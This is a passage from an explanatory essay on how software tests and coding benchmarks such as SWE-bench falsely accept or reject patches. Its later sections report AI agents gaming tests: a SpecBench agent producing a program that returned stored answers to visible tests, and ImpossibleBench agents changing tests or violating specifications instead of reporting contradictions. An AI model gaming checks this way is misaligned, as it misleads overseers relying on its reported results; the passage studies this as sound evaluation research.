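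Much of the gap comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly, which is better evidence that a test is faulty than a single failure. METR's patches had also failed, but one failed patch is weak evidence because models write many bad patches.

Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject correct work, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a particular patch that deserved to be merged. If a bad patch faces an unfair test, OpenAI counts the task as flawed, but METR does not count the patch as a false rejection. Maintainers also refuse some working code. In the METR study, they would have merged only about 68% of the original human patches, even though the projects had accepted them.

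METR's sample is small, and METR says it did not select the 31 patches at random. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. We can't conclude from METR's figure that only 4% of the tasks are unfair, or from OpenAI's that most are.

### SWE-bench Pro and its lists of requirements

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent false rejections by giving the agent more information. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, with gold patches that average 107 lines across four files. Like SWE-bench, it uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for grading.

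People rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, the list gives its exact wording. If the tests call new functions by name, the description also includes an "interface" with those names. With these additions, an agent would know that the message in the photo-program task must read "Upload failed: file is empty", and that the pylint task requires a function named `get_annotation`.

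GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains part of the drop, but the lists also make the work easier, because the agent can learn from them which behaviour matters and sometimes which file to change. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The builders also acknowledge that correct solutions to a task may fail its tests.

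### The July 2026 audit

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish requirements that nobody could have guessed from those a programmer could infer from nearby code. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks broken. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken.

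| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 did not solve them consistently | an automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the tasks reviewed | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
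| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI's headline estimate, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, lies between the two figures in the bottom row. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is therefore 16.4%, not 59.4%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so any faults the filter missed would raise the total.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

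- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the description doesn't give. OpenAI had called these "narrow" in February.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out behaviour that the hidden tests require and that an agent could not reasonably infer. These correspond to the earlier "wide" tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

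The reviewers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Because these tests let wrong patches through, the 30% estimate covers false acceptance as well as false rejection.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. It explained that issues and pull requests come from long exchanges between people, who don't write them as self-contained exercises. The tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they are often too strict for judging other solutions.

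An independent audit had already warned against the benchmark in February, the day after OpenAI recommended it. The auditor, who relied on Claude for at least some of the analysis, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. One task required that users could register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The lists of requirements often went well beyond what the tests needed, describing details of the gold patch that no test checked.

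The same audit found a task with incorrect tests from Flipt, a program that developers use to switch features on and off. Flipt had an "is not one of" rule that mistakenly behaved like "is one of". The number 3 is not among 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test requires "false". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so an agent that implements the rule correctly fails.

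### Would better-written tasks solve the problem?

Many of these faults look like editing mistakes. Someone could correct the number of spaces in the Open Library task, add the two missing issues to the sympy task, and fix the expected answer in the Flipt test. If they are editing mistakes, the audits found careless task-writing, and tests would judge real software well if the tasks were better written.

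Several groups have made such repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes one project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, that revised 102 of the public tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used AI models to compare instructions with tests and to decide whether the agent or the task caused each failed attempt. Its builders repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. These tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, over twice OpenAI's estimate of the broken share, but a task can need repair without being broken. For instance, the builders treated overly long requirements as a warning sign because they often repeated the gold patch.

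Writing the tasks from scratch is a more thorough remedy, and OpenAI now favours benchmarks created by experienced developers. *TestJack* (2026) examined one such benchmark, Datacurve's DeepSWE, and found 29 of its 113 tasks underspecified, although the benchmark's authors had written and reviewed every prompt themselves. The paper looked for unstated requirements that most of the models with passing attempts on the task had skipped. This is good evidence that careful authors still leave requirements out, but weaker evidence that the tests reject valid solutions, because models that skipped a requirement could still pass the benchmark's own tests.

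Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes the more modest proposal that every published ranking come with a record of its audits, including the hidden requirements its tests assume. Readers could then see which failures to discount, even if nobody had repaired the tasks.

A fuller description also changes what the task measures. Deng and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a change when given significant detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. Yet *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' own page about the benchmark, criticises other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues, on the grounds that real developers have to deal with them. SWE-bench Pro keeps such issues, but its lists remove much of the ambiguity. Working out what an issue requires is a large part of a programmer's skill, and an agent that receives the list has less chance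 to show it.

Even a patient author could not write down every requirement. The person who asked for the customer export knew she wanted to open it in a spreadsheet, but she had probably never heard of UTF-8, so she would not have listed it as a requirement. She discovered the requirement when she saw "JosÃ©" on her screen. In the scikit-learn case, nobody could have included the exact wording of the warning because it did not exist when the user opened the issue.

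Better-written tasks can therefore remove most false rejections from a benchmark, because an author can compare the description with the existing tests. They help much less with the export, where the requirement is missing from both the tests and the description. A skilled programmer might still find it by noticing that the program's older exports all start with the three-byte marker, asking which spreadsheet program the office uses, or sending the users a trial file. An agent on SWE-bench can examine older exports, but it has no user to ask and gets no feedback on its patch before grading.

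After the office complains, the programmer can add a test that reads the file the way the spreadsheet program does. The suite then covers accented names, and the next agent to change the export will have to get them right.

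## Wrong programs that pass their tests, and how far better tests catch them

Programmers often write a test like that only after somebody has run into the bug, and until then the wrong program passes the suite. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how likely a wrong program is to pass, though it leaves out much of what makes real bugs hard to catch.

### The odds of surviving random tests

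Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a share *p* of its possible inputs. A test on one random input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the program is wrong on one input in a thousand, 100 tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs nearly 3,000 tests. (In general the number is close to 3 divided by *p*.)

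| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.75% (the leap-year function) | 47% | 398 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | about 3 million |

This estimate is unreliable for real software, mainly because *p* depends on where the inputs come from. The 0.75% for the leap-year function assumes that every year is equally likely. But the function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester who draws years from a school's enrolment records could run a million tests without a failure, while a genealogist working with earlier years might hit the bug on the first day.

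Real tests also tend to resemble one another, as a hundred tests of years from the same decade would, so they usually catch fewer wrong programs than the same number of independent tests. A well-chosen test, such as the one for 1900, is more likely to catch a wrong program than a test picked at random.

The formula also describes a single program, whereas some tools generate many programs and keep whichever ones pass. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests, so out of a thousand such programs, about six will pass. If the tool also generated one correct program, most of the programs it keeps are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Long and Rinard of two tools that search for bug fixes, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct patches by orders of magnitude.

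### Repair tools that deleted the problem

Tools of this kind belong to the field of automated program repair, where researchers studied the problem years before AI models wrote patches. A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests and changes the code until every test passes. GenProg, one of the best known, deletes code or inserts copies of code from elsewhere in the same program. It runs the tests on each variant, favours those that pass more tests, and combines and changes them further. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

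Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave correct output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, with 0 meaning "no error", so a patched program could print nonsense and still pass. One of the programs under repair was the interpreter that runs PHP code, and Wu and colleagues note that the patched interpreter was part of the system that judged its own tests.

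Qi and colleagues counted 2 of the 105 bugs as correctly fixed by GenProg. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave correct output on every test, 104 in effect just removed functionality, for instance by deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Across the three repair tools in the study, such patches removed useful features and opened security holes.

Kali is a tool that can only remove functionality, built to see how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2.

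A program can pass its tests after a feature has been deleted, because many suites check some features lightly or not at all. Human programmers don't take a gap in the tests as permission to remove a feature, so a suite that works well for a human team can still mislead a tool guided only by test results.

Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with corrected scripts and, for every wrong patch, a test that exposed it. GenProg produced no patches, so the better tests stopped the wrong patches but did not lead the tool to correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch. A later tool could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 bugs from the Defects4J collection, extra tests often changed the patch but rarely turned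 a wrong one into a correct one.

### Judging a repair with tests the tool never saw

A fairer way to evaluate a repair tool is to give it one test suite and judge the result with another. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, did this with 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in an introductory course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, from a model solution.

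GenProg's patches had to pass every test in the instructor's suite, but the median patch passed only 75% of the tests in the other suite. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a machine-learning term for a solution that fits the examples it was built on but fails on new ones. When programs already passed most of the instructor's tests, a second repair tool in the study was more likely to break untested behaviour than to fix it, and GenProg improved them little. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs.

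Patches overfitted much more when the tool worked from the automatically generated suite. For example, a student's program to find the median, or middle value, of three numbers was nearly right. GenProg "repaired" it by adding a rule that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. Only one test in the generated suite had numbers in that order. It used 2, 0 and 1, where the third number happens to be the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the repaired program returns 8, whereas the student's version correctly returned 6.

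AI models can overfit to tests in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 449 tasks in which models wrote patches and a separate tool wrote tests for the same issues. Of the 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these generated tests, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. After the model revised its patches in response to the generated tests, 22 more passed them, but the number that passed them and failed the hidden evaluation rose by 14. For GPT-4o the increases were 22 and 13. Most of the apparent progress was therefore false acceptance, at least in this setup.

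### From ten tests to seven hundred

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions, was for years a standard way to compare AI models that write code. It averages 9.6 tests per function. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764.1 with a system called EvalPlus.

1. ChatGPT reads the benchmark's own solution and proposes a few difficult inputs.
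2. A program makes many variations of them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Conditions written for each task filter out inputs that the function need not handle.
4. The benchmark's solution and the model's code both run on every remaining input, and the model's code fails if the answers differ.

One task is to return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the items but then put them into a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep its contents in order. Small sets of numbers often come out sorted anyway, and they did for all of HumanEval's inputs. When EvalPlus used 6, 8, 1 as both lists, the function returned the items in the wrong order.

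Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. With the extra tests, the largest drop in pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher, so the weak tests had also affected the ranking. Some of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong.

The researchers then reduced the new suite to an average of 16.1 tests per function, which together caught nearly the same mistakes as the full suite. To find out which tests to keep, they first had to generate hundreds for each function.

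### Patches that passed SWE-bench Verified

Short functions are easy to run on thousands of inputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined changes to whole projects, using 877 patches that three coding agents wrote and that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. The researchers also ran the other tests, except those that only checked formatting or gave inconsistent results, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something. A benchmark can easily close this gap by running these existing tests.

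PatchDiff looks for mistakes that no existing test catches. It gives an AI model the agent's patch, the human patch and the surrounding code, and has the model write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

Different behaviour can still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong, and half of those had passed every test the developers had written. They judged 4 correct and could not decide on the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. One issue, for example, reported that the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a certain kind of figure to a file. The agent's patch stops the crash, but when the user loads the figure again, its link to the drawing window is empty. The human patch keeps the link available,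 but nobody had written down whether this was required.

If the sample is typical, about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong. This inflates the agents' scores by 6.2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but by 6.4 according to its body. The second figure fits the paper's other numbers, since 11.0% of the agents' average score of 58.5% is 6.4 points. Both figures count every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

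### A check silenced instead of repaired

One of the wrong patches concerns the mathematics library SymPy. A user tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while SymPy's automatic simplification was switched off. The attempt failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates were real numbers.

SymPy is meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates. It computes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises an error if the result counts as true. In Python the number 0 counts as false, so a real coordinate normally passes. With simplification off, the result always counted as true, so the check rejected real coordinates too.

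The human fix changes the condition in the check, so that SymPy raises the error only if it can establish that the imaginary part is not zero. The agent's patch keeps the faulty condition and skips the whole check whenever simplification is off.

| Point, with simplification off | Before | Agent's patch | Human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | refused | accepted | accepted |
| (*i*, 1), where *i* is the imaginary unit | refused | accepted | refused |

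The benchmark's tests covered the first row, which is what the user had complained about, and PatchDiff generated a test for the second. The agent did what the issue asked but also disabled a safeguard. Its patch is one of 11, out of the 22 that were certainly wrong, that fix the reported problem but break something else. Another 6 fix the problem only for some inputs. In the SymPy case, the researchers had to know how two other functions worked before they could tell from the code that the patch was wrong, but the generated test shows it in a single line.

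### Coverage and mutation testing

Even if a good enough suite would have caught all these mistakes, we would still need a way to tell whether a suite is good before a bug gets through.

The usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test cannot detect a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. The body of the faulty leap-year function is a single line, so one test for 2023 gives complete coverage. This doesn't reveal that the century rule is missing, because coverage counts only lines that exist. Even when a faulty line runs, the test fails only if it checks something that the fault affects.

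Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that coverage and fault detection were only weakly to moderately related among test suites of the same size. Smith and colleagues similarly found that repair tools given more of the instructor's tests overfitted less, but the relationship wasn't strong.

Mutation testing measures the suite more directly. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each changed version, or mutant. If the tests still pass, they cannot detect that fault. Here is the correct leap-year rule:

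```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A mutant that drops everything after "and" is the earlier faulty function, which passed its three tests. A tester who sees this mutant survive has to find a year for which the two versions give different results, and soon finds 1900.

Some mutants in mutation testing behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. For example, replacing "!= 0" with "> 0" in the leap-year rule has no effect, because in Python these remainders are never negative. Someone has to recognise such mutants and set them aside. Mutation testing also works best when a correct version already exists. Mutating the faulty leap-year function would produce variations on the wrong rule, and there would be no century rule to remove.

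### Checks that don't need the right answer

A tester without a correct version of the program can still state a property that every correct answer must have. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and checks that the program's output for each one has that property. The median of three numbers, for instance, must be one of the three, at least two of them must be no larger than it, and at least two must be no smaller. These conditions allow only one answer, so a tester could check the student's median function on a million random triples without working out any medians by hand.

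Metamorphic testing compares a program's answers with each other, as the earlier check did for years 400 apart. For the median, changing the order of the numbers must not change the result. GenProg's patched program passed its test with 2, 0 and 1, but it returns 2 when given the same numbers in the order 1, 0 and 2. This check would therefore have caught the overfitted patch without new numbers or an expected answer.

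The same idea could have helped with SymPy. Switching off simplification should not change which points the library accepts, and both the original buggy code and the agent's patch would have failed a test of this relation.

Both techniques still depend on someone thinking of the right fact, and a wrong program can satisfy many true facts. For example, a function that always returned the largest of three numbers would pass the reordering check.

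More general properties take less thought to specify but catch fewer errors. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that an earlier study had labelled as overfitted, but adding it to a repair tool led to only one more correct repair. Opad also detected a memory error with one valid patch. The error was unrelated to the bug under repair, but Opad's verdict alone couldn't show that the patch wasn't at fault.

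### Comparison with a reference program

EvalPlus and PatchDiff both use an existing solution as the test oracle. Such a comparison can run on any number of inputs, and nobody has to write down a single expected answer. Outside benchmarks, however, there is rarely a second program that already does the same job. (An older version of the same program can serve when a change is supposed to leave its behaviour alone.)

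The comparison also treats every behaviour of the reference program as a requirement. Wu and colleagues describe a study that compared 638 patches with the developers' own fixes. Previous researchers had labelled 257 of the patches correct, and the comparison flagged 16 of those as wrong. Closer inspection showed that 10 were wrong and 6 were false alarms, caused by inputs the program was never meant to receive or by peculiarities of the reference.

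Even in a sample that experts had already approved, the method found real mistakes, but more than a third of its alarms were false. The 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study suggest that in large projects it is often unclear whether a patch is correct.

### Strengthening the benchmarks

Several projects have combined these techniques to add tests to SWE-bench. *UTBoost* (2025) had AI models write extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of 584 patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new ones. That percentage covers only tasks with known gaps, so it is a poor estimate of the failure rate across the whole benchmark.

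*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its system first has an AI model write new tests for each issue, and rewrites those that seem to depend on details of the human patch. It then finds lines that are connected with the change but that no test runs, and adds tests for them. Finally, a model writes mutants, which here are whole patches that look reasonable and pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. If a mutant also passes the new tests, the system adds a test that catches it.

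The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified that had previously passed. They rejected at least one patch on half of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

The stages contributed unequally. The first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. The coverage stage, which got more of the code to run, raised this only to 198, while adding mutants to look for specific mistakes brought it to 251.

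Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have stronger tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Yu and colleagues call the 2,184 rejected patches incorrect, but their evidence is weaker than PatchDiff's evidence about its 22. One example is an issue with how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The human patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and they fail if the password is stored as a number. This is a weakness if Django is supposed to accept such passwords, but otherwise the new test is rejecting those patches for leaving out a precaution that nobody asked for.

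The researchers knew of this danger and inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. On 53 tasks (10.6%), they found tests that enforced particular details of the human patch, even though the system had already tried to remove such tests automatically. They corrected these before computing the results above. They also examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. The most common types were faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). The sorting had no category for acceptable patches, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 were acceptable.

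A program has to pass every test in the suite, so adding a test can remove programs from the accepted set but never add them. A new test can therefore reduce the number of wrong programs accepted, but it can also increase the number of correct programs rejected. The value of this trade depends on whether each new test checks a genuine requirement, which someone has to judge from outside the suite.

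Models still struggle to write test suites that accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark with 619 tasks and over 82,000 patches. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the human fix for 59.3% of tasks. They also agreed with the official verdict on every sampled patch for only 9.2% of tasks. This standard is strict, because a single disagreement fails the task and the official verdicts contain errors. The gap is still large enough to show that a test can reproduce a bug but be poor at telling right patches from wrong ones.

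Some of the missing tests concern code that the issue doesn't mention. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another Django example, an issue about `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. A patch can correct the output of `escape()` but omit a change that this makes necessary in `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. The developers' tests check only `escape()`, so the patch passes. Extra tests around only the edited lines will miss the omission too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they may overlook such connections because they search for relevant code only within the function or class that the patch edits.

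### Proof, and what it proves

Formal verification avoids sampling. The programmer states in logic what inputs a program may receive (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). The programmer or an AI model then writes a proof that the code meets the postcondition for every permitted input, and another program checks each step of the proof. If the proof holds, *p* is zero measured against the specification, though the specification itself may permit wrong answers.

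*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the specification was at fault. The benchmark contains 1,006 problems from the programming websites Codeforces and LeetCode, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof. In LeetCode problem 34, the program receives a sorted list and a target number, and must return the first and last positions of the target, or −1 for both if the target is absent.

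The first version of the specification covered the case of an absent target but did not require each position in the answer to be −1 or a number from 0 upwards. It therefore accepted −9 and −8 as the answer for a list that contained the target. A human reader would see at once that a list has no position −9, but the answer broke none of the written conditions, so a program that returned it could have had a valid proof of correctness. Adding the missing condition fixed the specification.

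They found the gap by testing each problem's postconditions on wrong answers, which they collected by running mutants of the correct program and by altering correct answers directly. They were able to translate 85% of the postconditions into programs that could run on these answers. Any postcondition that accepted a wrong answer was too weak. This exposed 60 faulty postconditions, about 7% of those translated, even though experts had reviewed the specifications when the benchmark was built.

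Proofs also take a lot of work to write. The longest program in VeriContest has 334 lines, and the longest proof has 1,769. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tried, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, but an adequate specification for only 57.2% and a valid proof for 13.8%. It produced all three for 6.8%. VeriContest also leaves out problems that need decimal numbers or certain common data structures, because its verification tool doesn't support them.

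Contest problems are relatively easy to specify, since the author of the specification only has to translate the problem statement. A specification for the customer export might require that every name read back intact as UTF-8. Even if a programmer proved that the export meets this requirement for every possible name, the office would still see "JosÃ©".

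## What happens when tests become the target

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. The chance that a passing program is correct also depends on what share of the programs tested are correct, so a pass doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance.

If half of 1,000 attempts at a task are correct, and the tests accept all 500 correct programs and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 1% of the attempts are correct, the same tests accept 10 correct programs and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so about 83% of the accepted programs are wrong.

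| Share of attempts that are right | Right programs accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong programs accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

(In general, if a share *r* of attempts is right and the suite accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the wrong share of accepted programs is *f*(1 − *r*) / (*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)).)

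A competent programmer who thinks a task through and then runs the tests is near the top of the table. A tool that generates many attempts and keeps whichever one passes can be near the bottom, especially on a task that is too hard for it. If it runs for long enough, it will almost always find a program that passes. But if only 1% of its attempts are correct, the first program to pass has an 83% chance of being wrong, however many attempts it took to find.

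The 5% can change too, because it describes the mistakes of a particular group of authors, such as people who get things wrong by accident. Training on test results also rewards wrong programs that pass, so more and more of the mistakes are ones the suite can't detect. The suite can therefore become less reliable without anyone changing it.

### Trying again until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of repeated attempts at problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They kept programs that passed the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to check whether those programs were correct.

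Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Some models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. This happens whenever a single attempt by the stronger model is more likely to be correct than a program from the weaker model that has passed the tests.

For several models, later passes were also less likely to be correct than earlier ones, even though each attempt was independent of the last. This is because easy tasks drop out after an attempt or two, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong.

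Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and the rest as hard, with 13% right. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, but this rises to 42% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 58% if it comes on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to give up after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing.

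The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are small. For some model families the decline was much more gradual, and the researchers could not explain why. The arithmetic applies to any model and any imperfect suite, but a stronger model moves up the table on tasks it can do.

### Fitting, retrieving and interfering

Reward hacking is AI researchers' term for earning a high score on a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. With test suites, the term covers several rather different behaviors.

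One problem is overfitting to the visible tests, as GenProg did with the median function. The code's author may overfit without meaning to, and new tests can expose it.

An agent can also pass the tests with a fix that somebody else wrote, which it recalls from training or finds during the task. Passing this way is no evidence that the agent could have written the fix itself. New tests won't expose the reuse, because the patch is right. Reusing a fix might even be good practice in a job, since programmers look up existing fixes all the time.

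Finally, an agent can interfere with the check, for example by changing the tests or the program that runs them. The score then carries no information about the patch. This too can happen by accident, as when GenProg altered the PHP interpreter that was used to help judge whether it passed its own tests.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how far agents fit their programs to visible tests. Each of its 30 tasks is to write a whole program from a specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a reader for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

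The agent can see and run tests that each check one feature. The researchers grade its program with hidden tests that combine features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so the hidden tests add no requirements.

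The gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share what they needed to work together.

Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

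Nearly all the visible scores were close to 100%, so they hardly distinguished one model from another. Weaker models did worse on the hidden tests and so had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had one. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how its repeated attempts were organised.

One run is an example of selection. The task was to write a compiler that translates programs in the language C into instructions a machine can run. At one point the agent had a real compiler that partly worked. Later it produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers.

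| Program from the same run | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly working compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search procedure kept the second program because it had the higher visible score. Every step was automatic, and someone who saw only that score would have thought the project was nearly finished.

The gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality than as a measure of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Tests that combine features are harder than tests of single features, so an unfinished program with no exploits will usually have a gap too, as the partly working compiler did. When the researchers read a sample of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing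 to work together were much more common. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap alone doesn't show that a program works.

They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written elsewhere under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures were on invalid programs that it should have refused to compile. Its developers had relied on a well-known suite that contains only valid programs, so the agent was never told that the compiler had to reject invalid ones.

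Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but the original tests didn't require it.

More searching did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible measure was a simple speed test, and the hidden one was performance in realistic use. The share of tasks with a gain on the speed test but not in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

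### When the tests contradict the instructions

A gap between two scores can't show whether an agent knew it was taking a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closer to showing this by using tasks whose tests no program can pass while following the specification. The benchmark started with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems. An AI model then changed the expected result in one test or added a test that contradicted an existing one.

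Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. They could pass only by writing a program that violated the specification or by changing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered result.

These figures don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Under the specification for one task, new option names were to replace outdated ones, but the altered test passed only if the program preferred an old one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to pass the test and explained that this preserved compatibility with older code. The researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. The instructions had already established whether to follow the specification or the test,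 although programmers on real projects are sometimes right to trust a test over a description, because tests often contain requirements that nobody wrote elsewhere.

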